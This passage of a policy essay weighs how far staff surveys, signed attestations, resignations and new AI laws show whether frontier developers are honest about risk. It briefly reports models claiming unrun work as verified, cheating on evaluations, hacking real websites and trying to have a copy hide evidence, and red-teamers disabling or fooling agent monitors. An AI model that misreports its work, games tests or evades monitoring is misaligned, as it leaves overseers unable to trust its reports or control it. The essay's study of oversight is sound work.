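Advisers weren't randomly assigned to the two versions of the exam. Those who took the older version qualified earlier, many of them before or during the financial crisis, and may have differed in ways that the comparison missed. The researchers controlled for experience and found that a change in who chose to take the exam didn't explain the whole result. Some misconduct also goes unrecorded, and advisers who know the rules well may be better at keeping theirs off the record. Even so, a difference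 of a quarter in people's behavior over several years is much more impressive than a better quiz score.

The exam differs from the hospital's course in ways that could explain the contrast. Candidates have to pass it before they can give investment advice, so they have a strong reason to study, and they can't close the page after ten seconds. The questions are also about decisions they will soon face. The study suggests that a pass in a demanding exam, taken early, is better evidence about later behavior than a record that someone sat through a yearly course. However, it doesn't show which of the exam's features matters, and it doesn't compare training with no training, because both versions of the exam included ethics.

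The older exam also seems to have affected where people were willing to work. Advisers who had passed it were more likely to leave employers involved in scandals, including Wells Fargo after news broke in 2016 that the bank had opened millions of fake accounts. When more of these advisers left a firm in one year, a scandal was more likely to break there the next year. Sutherland attributes this to employees often seeing early signs of wrongdoing, such as aggressive sales practices or a failure to discipline offenders.

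## Staff and company statements used in AI risk assessments

AI developers already use their employees' opinions as evidence that their models are safe. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its best model could not replace a junior researcher, mainly because of a survey of 16 employees. Outside evaluators also base part of their assessments on what insiders tell them about how a company trained a model. Many of these statements are judgments or forecasts, which are harder to check than a bank employee's statement that they asked permission before buying shares.

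### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic worries that a model able to do AI research by itself could speed up progress so much that no one could manage the risks. Its *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low", on the grounds that Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, was far from able to take over all the work.

Automated tests could no longer show that Opus 4.6 fell short of an entry-level researcher. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have shown this, but the model scored 0.613. On another set, it reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks. In the *System Card* (2026) released with the model, Anthropic therefore based its conclusion "primarily" on the staff survey. It admitted that the case was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

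The survey asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and "scaffolding", the software that helps a model work through long tasks. Five of the 16 respondents initially gave answers that implied it could, and Anthropic contacted all five.

| Could the model replace an entry-level researcher? | First answers | After Anthropic contacted the five |
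|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic had a good reason to ask the five again, because several of them had given inconsistent answers. For example, some answers implied that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic concluded that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. But it followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. Any misreading of the question by the other 11 would have gone uncorrected, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring.

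The reasons staff gave are probably more useful than the count. They said that the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't understand the organization's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. Someone could check those claims against records of the model's work. Staff estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, which suggests that they used it very differently or that some were guessing.

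### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report. Anthropic gave it the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, neither of which was public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. All 16 employees could sincerely have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which would be a poor basis for calling the risk very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting employees enter their own percentage.

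The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, the next level of Anthropic's safeguards, and its introduction stated that staff's answers would be a main input into deciding whether the model had reached that level. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this could lead staff to understate what the model could do, but rated it a minor problem. The answers mattered less because Anthropic decided to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, which it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

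METR was more worried about whether people can judge how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. If Anthropic's staff had made the same mistake, they would have overrated the model, so the mistake wouldn't undermine a reassuring result. Still, the trial shows that people can sincerely but badly misjudge their own work, and having them sign a statement wouldn't correct the error.

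Even accurate answers would have left a gap in the argument. METR pointed out that progress could speed up dramatically if a model ran all the experiments, even if humans still chose the research direction. The survey's main question was about replacing a researcher, so every employee could have truthfully answered "unlikely" about a model that was already dangerous in this way.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its reasons came mostly from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use with no credible account of the model automating a dangerous field. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed.

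The review also found a reporting error. Anthropic had written that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. It told METR in correspondence that one of the five people it had contacted never directly answered the question, although it thought this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic had therefore counted a missing answer as a no. METR published two versions of its review in May, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would correct the report by disclosing the missing answer and adding that the scaffolding improvements in the question were "modest".

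One missing answer out of 16 hardly changes the conclusion, but outsiders learned about it only because METR could ask about the follow-up. If each respondent had needed to sign a final answer, the 16th form would have been missing, and reporting that answer as a no would have been much harder.

### How Anthropic assessed later models

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. Anthropic didn't follow up with them this time, though it suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had.

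Those five were 28% of the respondents, compared with 31% who initially gave similar answers about Opus 4.6. Yet Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a bigger advance than the previous trend suggested, so a survey that measured capability well should probably have shown an increase. The groups were so small that the lack of an increase could easily be due to chance, but their size is also a reason not to rely heavily on the count.

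By then, Anthropic's conclusion depended mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety framework. The officer had talked to employees and watched research progress, and thought the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic conceded that it was "inherently difficult to make [the judgment's] basis legible". The judgment was much like an executive's attestation without sub-certifications, because outsiders had to trust one person's summary of what many others had said.

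In June, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported no staff survey in its assessment of automated research. Anthropic relied instead on its everyday experience with the model and on examples from 886 sampled uses. In 41 of those uses, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one case, it told an employee that a revised reporting tool was "verified end-to-end" without having run it, and the tool failed as soon as the employee tried it.

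These records are better evidence than opinions about what a model might do in three months. They aren't independent, though, since Anthropic used Claude to find the failures and chose which ones to publish. Anthropic also relied on internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research, and kept many of them secret for competitive reasons.

A manager who signs that a safety test took place may be relying on an engineer who relied on an AI model. If the model wrongly reported that the test had run, both people could sign a false statement in good faith. A company could reduce this risk by requiring the engineer to check the test's output before signing.

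Anthropic's next risk report, in August, still included staff opinion. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that substantial numbers of engineers said AI could replace junior employees within several months. Anthropic also built a test from technical problems that its staff had already solved. Its best internal model correctly diagnosed 62.8% of them, below the 85% that Anthropic thought would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. This test depends less on what employees expect, though the company still chooses the problems and sets the threshold.

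In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Claude's review of the report, which disclosed that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. A single company rating does not show that kind of disagreement. If each senior person had to sign the rating or explain in writing why they would not, and the company published the result, outsiders could learn how many had objected.

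### What developers tell outside evaluators

An evaluator can run a model but can't see how the company trained it. This matters because evaluators often read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, to find out whether it is deliberately doing badly on a test. If the company has trained the model to make that reasoning look harmless, the reasoning could hide the fact that the model is underperforming on purpose.

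When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. It also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading. METR could check the model's behavior by running more tests, but it had to rely on OpenAI's statements for facts about the model that only the company could see.

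A developer can also get facts about its training wrong by accident. Anthropic disclosed that technical errors had exposed the chain of thought to training pressure in a small fraction of Mythos 5's training, as had happened with some earlier models. An engineer who knew the company's policy but not about the errors could have honestly attested that this never happened. A better question would be who had searched the training records for such errors, and when.

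In early 2026, METR extended this approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents working inside these companies could start operating outside their control. The companies answered a questionnaire, let METR test internal models and showed it non-public evidence. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR might disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, it had left out nothing else important to its conclusions. This statement is useful to readers because somebody outside the companies had seen the withheld material and vouched that it didn't change the conclusions.

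OpenAI updated its answers to the questionnaire's key claims for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR needed the company's help more than usual because the model cheated so often on METR's tests. METR normally estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered none of its figures reliable. It based its conclusion that the model couldn't fully automate AI research partly on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

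METR was also reassured that OpenAI had shared incidents in which the model misbehaved, including by trying to have another copy of itself hide evidence. It reasoned that a company able to catch these incidents would probably catch worse behavior too. But METR could see only the incidents that OpenAI had found and shared. It warned that future models might get better at avoiding detection, and that an evaluator would need deep access to internal systems to tell whether they had.

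Companies may find it difficult to certify that a list of incidents is complete. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in 2026 and disclosed three in which its models had hacked real websites. Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully answered whether it could affirm that these were the only such runs. An honest official might be unable to sign that affirmation without knowing about every run the company had ever made. The official could sign a statement that a search of the 141,006 runs had found three, if it also described how the search worked and which runs it left out.

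### Assessors inside the companies

Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, so a current model would find it very hard to do the same. A questionnaire answer such as "we monitor our agents" would not have revealed either finding.

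Anthropic said in August that a METR tester had found several new weaknesses in its monitoring, but none as severe as the ones it already knew about. Staff knew things that the tester didn't, so a frank statement from the monitoring team could have been more informative than the outside test. It would probably be most useful to ask staff to list the weaknesses they know about first and then let an outsider look for others.

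Anthropic made this kind of access more permanent in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

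An embedded assessor could test a developer's answers in ways that an outside reader can't. The assessor could check a claim that the company monitors all its agents by picking runs at random from the computing records and looking for the matching monitoring logs. They could check a staff survey by reading the original replies and speaking to respondents without their managers present. In both cases the assessor, rather than the company, has to choose the sample.

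METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) shows how much such access can add. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks. They found that when they started, it didn't cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. In June, METR had praised OpenAI's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments". The two statements can both be true because a training run is not a deployment. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models.

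Developers have also given up some of their control over what evaluators publish:

| Arrangement | Developer's rights before publication |
|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, May 2026 | Could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report on four developers, 2026 | Could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but not edit the report |
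| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve it, and could legally block conclusions about risk based on non-public information |
| METR staff inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Can require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| Assessors inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

A company's power to veto publication weakens a favorable review as evidence, because readers can't know whether the company would have allowed an unfavorable one. In May, Anthropic let METR publish a critical review without redactions. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the June evaluation only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR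 still told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

The comparison with bank examiners is somewhat generous, because examiners work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, while METR is inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts free access to models and needs the companies' cooperation to continue this work. That could make an assessor reluctant to publish something that would end the arrangement.

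### Evidence from resignations

Some insiders express their views by resigning. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken".

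A resignation is more credible than a critical answer on a survey because employees who leave give up their salary and may damage their prospects elsewhere in the industry. They also often know things that outsiders don't. In the study of American investment advisers, a scandal at a firm was more likely in the year after an unusually large number of its advisers with more ethics training left.

A large company will eventually lose someone in protest, even if it behaves well. Suppose that 2% of safety staff resign in protest each year at a company that keeps its promises, and 6% at one that doesn't. Any given employee is then three times as likely to resign at the second company. But if each company has 100 safety staff who decide independently, at least one will resign in about 87% of years at the first company and in nearly every year at the second. A report that someone has resigned is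 therefore only about 1.15 times as likely at a company that breaks its promises as at one that keeps them. Outsiders would learn more from the number of protest resignations, or from the resignation of someone whose job they already had reason to watch.

Robinson's departure is more informative for that reason. Whoever leads the writing of a company's safety reports knows what the drafts left out and how colleagues reacted to bad news. Even so, "broken" could describe anything from skipped tests to unpleasant meetings. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). The reply doesn't really answer the criticism of its culture, but that criticism is too general to check.

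Coxon's warning is broader. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. This personal estimate, which was not a company reply, suggests that someone who stayed shares much of Coxon's fear about the future. A developer could keep every promise in its safety framework and still be building something that its own staff consider extremely dangerous, so Coxon's resignation is better evidence about whether those promises are adequate than about whether Anthropic has broken them.

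Departing employees may be unable to give details because of confidentiality agreements, and some may have personal grievances. Those who stay have reasons to speak well of the company, including their pay and their friends there. Neither group faces a penalty for an honest misjudgment. Some AI laws punish developers for false statements, but an opinion about a company's culture is hard to prove false.

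Resignations can make later staff statements less informative. On October 8, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called for resignations in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many employees who prioritize safety do leave, the companies will lose the people most likely to answer "already possible" on a survey or refuse to sign a statement. The next survey could then look more reassuring even if the models had become more dangerous.

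## Who must sign what under AI safety laws and pledges

The staff surveys and questionnaires behind developers' risk assessments are mostly voluntary. Laws in the United States and Europe now require developers to make some statements about safety, but those statements nearly always come from the company, without a named person's signature. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require signatures from outside auditors. Leaders of six AI companies signed a safety pledge at the White House in September 2026, but breaking it carries no legal penalty.

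| Instrument | Who makes the statement | What it covers | Penalty for falsehood | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company | Catastrophic risk and compliance with its own safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | State attorney general and a new state office |
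| EU code of practice | The company | Its framework, risk assessments and serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed): report on each new model | The company | The model's risks and test results | Up to $1 million per violation per day, if the company knew | Federal and state attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed): yearly audit | The outside firm's lead auditor | Whether the company followed its framework | No fine for the auditor | Commerce Department, US attorney general |
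| FRONTIER Act (proposed): licensed verification | The verifier's lead partner | Whether the company's safeguards are adequate | Loss of the verifier's license | Commerce Department, US attorney general |
| White House accord | Company leaders | Promises of future controls and audits | None | An auditor the company hires |

### California's ban on false statements

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have started training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. Its stricter rules apply only to "large" developers, those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. As Kodama and Chen explain, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework. Large developers must also send summaries, normally every three months, to the state's emergency services office of their assessments of catastrophic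 risk from using their models internally.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to required reports, so a statement in a blog post could violate it.

Under SB 53, a developer has a defense if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that only forty people can reach its model weights, and the person who wrote the announcement sincerely believes this but never asked for the access list. A court might find that the statement was made in good faith but was unreasonable. Under the federal false-statement law, sincere belief would normally be enough to avoid conviction. SB 53 therefore gives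 companies more reason to check their facts than the federal law does, although any fine falls on the company, not the writer.

The fine is also tiny for the largest developers. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and the bad publicity might cost more than the fine.

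SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, so the attorney general has no regular source of evidence about whether companies' statements are true. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which suggests that verification is still the weaker part of this approach.

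### Protection for employees who report problems

For now, the state is probably most likely to learn of a false statement from an employee. Kodama and Chen describe two ways California protects AI staff. Employees who assess or manage risk may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or a superior or colleague with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but not proof. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must update them monthly on the investigation.

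California's general employment law forbids retaliation against any employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to the government or to a suitable superior. SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding, so breaking a promise in it now violates state law. An employee who reports the broken promise is therefore protected from retaliation, whether or not they work on risk.

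Employees outside California don't get this protection, and neither law clearly covers a warning to a journalist. SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward, whereas the head of security who sued the defense contractor MORSE received $851,000. An AI researcher who expects to lose friends and future job offers by reporting an employer might reasonably decide to resign quietly instead.

Managers don't always act on internal warnings. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the White House ceremony that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An anonymous internal channel does little good if it leads to the same executives. The right to go to the attorney general could help in such a case if the employee knows about it. SB 53 requires developers to give the relevant employees clear notice of their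 rights.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Kodama and Chen note two main differences. Under New York's law, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and must publish more detailed frameworks. The amended law also gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, a new office to oversee developers.

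That department already collects signed statements about cybersecurity. Every year, companies covered by its cybersecurity rules must file a statement signed by their highest-ranking executive and their head of information security. The two officers either certify that the company materially complied during the previous year or acknowledge that it did not and describe the gaps. The second option gives an honest executive something true to sign when the company has fallen short. An AI developer that had skipped a promised test could use such a form to admit it, and the regulator would learn about the problem without having to guess why someone had refused to sign.

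Illinois has also adopted a framework similar to California's, according to Ziosi.

### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act sets safety duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it has to show compliance by other means. A signature is a promise about future conduct and isn't evidence that a company has done anything yet. Signatories provide that evidence later, in the frameworks, risk reports and incident reports they give to the European AI Office.

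The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026. The maximum fine is far larger than in California. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to 3% of that, or $1.5 billion. The AI Act also lets the Commission fine a company that answers its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The code goes further than the American laws in governing how companies treat their risk staff. Signatories must let employees openly challenge decisions about risk, and must give risk managers enough resources, independence and incentives to estimate risk correctly. A manager whose bonus depends on releasing a model on time would seem to lack those incentives. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against people who report serious risks to the authorities, and must tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. Kodama and Chen add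 that, from August 2026, employees with contracts under EU law can enforce their protection against retaliation.

The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know how. Such a survey is almost the opposite of an attestation, because nobody can hold a respondent to an answer. But anonymity suits this question, because employees who fear their manager are unlikely to admit it under their own name, and a company that required signed statements about its culture would probably get flattering ones.

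The code also requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test each new model, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. It recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with the model before release. Evaluators test the model directly, but they learn less about whether the company keeps its other promises.

### The auditor's signature in the FRONTIER Act

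The most detailed American proposal for signed statements is a House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed on July 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that the bill's contents come from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

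The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every large developer to hire an outside firm each year to audit whether it had followed its own safety framework. The act defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The firm would have access to the records, systems and staff it reasonably needed, but the developer could restrict note-taking or require the auditors to work on its premises.

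The audit report would have to state whether the developer had "substantially complied" and explain any material departures from the framework. It would also have to assess whether the developer had put senior people in charge of the framework and given them enough power. The lead auditor would sign to certify the results. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

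An outside auditor who has seen the records is in a much better position to sign than an executive relying on a chain of managers. But the audit firm wouldn't need a license, and the bill fines developers for breaking the audit rules but sets no fine for an auditor who certifies falsely. The auditor might still face a lawsuit or prosecution under other laws, but the main pressure would be the risk to the firm's reputation.

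### Licensed verifiers

The largest companies would have to hire a second outside firm, called an "independent verification organization" in the bill and licensed by the Commerce Department. This requirement would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The yearly auditor checks whether a company followed its framework, while the verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are good enough.

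At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The verifier's lead partner would sign to certify four things:

- The report is accurate and omits nothing material.
- The verifier was qualified to do the assessment.
- The verifier has no conflicts of interest, as the department's rules define them.
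- The assessment followed the department's rules.

The statement about accuracy has no "to my knowledge" qualifier, unlike the one that American chief executives sign about their accounts. This is demanding because a verifier can't be sure that a developer has shown it everything. The report must therefore describe any important limits on what the verifier could see, so that an honest partner can sign without overstating what they know.

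The standard itself is much vaguer. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines partly as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident. Two competent verifiers could disagree completely about that balance, so it would be very hard to prove that either had signed a false statement.

A signature also wouldn't stay valid indefinitely. If new information showed that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, or that something the developer had told the department was no longer accurate, the verifier would have seven days to submit another report. The verifier would first have to discover the change, but it couldn't then wait months, as MORSE did with its cybersecurity score.

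The bill prohibits verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting material facts, but again it sets no fine. The department would have to revoke the license of a verifier that failed in its duties. Since verifiers send their reports to the government, the ordinary federal law on false statements would probably apply too. The bill also shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, but the shield removes one of the strongest reasons for a verifier to be careful.

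### What developers and their staff would have to say

The bill would require a developer to publish a report on its risk assessments and their results before releasing a new model. It would forbid the developer to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" or give a false impression in that report. It makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but this adds little, because a company that knows a statement is false can hardly be making it in good faith. Under California's rule, by contrast, a careless statement can be illegal even if the company believed it.

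Proving what a company knew can be difficult, because the person writing the report may not know that a test failed, and the engineer who does know may never see the report. If the government did prove a violation, each day it continued would count separately, so a false report left uncorrected for 30 days could cost the company up to $30 million.

The bill is stricter about what the largest developers tell the Commerce Department after each verifier's assessment. A material misrepresentation or omission in those statements could bring the same fine, and the government wouldn't have to prove the company knew about it.

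Nobody at the developer would have to sign any of this. Large developers would file a yearly disclosure statement naming a contact person, whose only responsibility would be to receive inquiries. The bill's one criminal penalty, up to ten years in prison, is for willfully defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a dangerous model. An executive who approved a false safety report would not face prison under the bill, even if the report helped the company avoid such an order.

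The bill also has no whistleblower protection. Members of the public could confidentially report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and an employee could presumably use the same channel. But the department would have to review only developers' reports, so it could ignore the employee's.

### The bill's prospects and its effect on state law

Congress has made little visible progress on the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

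If the bill did pass, states could no longer adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. It is unclear whether the obligations in the California, New York and Illinois laws would count as "new". If they did, developers would be subject to a narrower federal ban on misleading statements instead of California's broad one. The bill would also probably stop a state from requiring AI executives to certify that they had followed their frameworks, since such a certification is a disclosure about managing catastrophic risk.

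California's general employment law should survive, because the bill exempts laws that don't target AI developers. That law would also protect employees in California who reported violations of the FRONTIER Act. Employees in other states would depend on whatever protection their own state offers.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the company signers were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's Elon Musk.

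Each company promised four layers of oversight. It would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again. An independent committee of the company's board would receive the results and make sure the company fixed any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and, according to the text, it may later make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

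Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. The accord has personal signatures, which the laws lack, but the signers only made a promise, and nobody has to sign a later statement that the company kept it.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies set them at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, gives the dates. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it now owns.

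| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

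Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The meeting makes failure easier to see because, on January 1, anyone can ask a company which auditor it hired, and an evasive answer would be embarrassing.

But a company can meet that deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have only agreed to "aim" for the board meeting. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside assessors working inside the company, so they may have to change little. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and unless the company publishes them, the public will learn only that it hired an auditor.

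State law could still give the accord some indirect force. A developer could violate California's ban on misleading statements by falsely announcing that its new auditor had found its safeguards against catastrophic risk to be working, though not by saying nothing about the result.

### Making executives certify

One way to strengthen these rules is to make an executive sign for the company's compliance. Anthropic comes close to this in proposing that each developer name a responsible officer and confirm that it has implemented its commitments. Its proposal would fit easily into the FRONTIER Act, whose auditors would already have to assess whether the company had put senior people in charge.

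The best argument for a certificate is that it would settle whose knowledge counts. If the law required a named officer to ask the testing and security teams for their results before signing, the company could less easily claim that what an engineer knew never reached the report's author. OpenAI's executives received safety warnings, according to the New York Times. They would have been in a much harder position if they had also had to certify that they had disclosed every serious warning to the board.

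Sarbanes-Oxley has rarely been enforced and its effect on companies' accounts is uncertain, which is a reason for modest expectations. Developers could also weaken their frameworks before anyone signs. The FRONTIER Act would limit this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements and by making developers publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

The chief executive should sign as well as the safety officer, because a safety officer who can't stop a release could end up with the blame, as many compliance officers fear. A form like New York's would let both admit a failure. Developers can fairly object that executives shouldn't risk prosecution over forecasts about a new technology, which is a good reason to limit the certificate to facts and exclude judgments about future risk.

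### A regulator modeled on FINRA

A more ambitious idea is to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private nonprofit that oversees American brokerage firms. Most firms that deal in securities with the public must join it and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules for its member firms, inspects the firms, and can fine or expel them. The SEC supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

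FINRA also requires each member firm's chief executive to certify every year that the firm has processes to maintain, test and update its compliance procedures, and that the chief executive has met with the chief compliance officer at least once in the past twelve months. The certificate is little evidence of whether the firm obeyed the rules. But the chief executive knows personally whether the meeting happened, so they can't blame a subordinate if that part is false.

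The main arguments for an AI version are expertise and speed. Few government officials have trained a frontier model, and civil service pay makes it hard to hire people who have. An industry-funded body could offer higher salaries and update technical rules faster than Congress could amend a law. The companies have already taken a small step in this direction by agreeing to meet regularly and set standards.

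The obvious objection is that developers would choose their own regulators. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single brokerage can easily threaten its existence, whereas if the six companies behind the White House accord set up a similar body, each would provide a sixth of its budget on average. Most of its inspectors would have worked for those companies, and many would hope to return. Members might welcome a rival's punishment, but they would all benefit from lenient rules.

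FINRA's design partly addresses this objection. Membership is compulsory, so a firm can't leave because it dislikes an inspection. Public representatives outnumber industry representatives on its board, and the SEC can intervene if FINRA is too lenient. An AI body funded like FINRA would lack the features that make FINRA a regulator if membership were voluntary and no public agency oversaw it.

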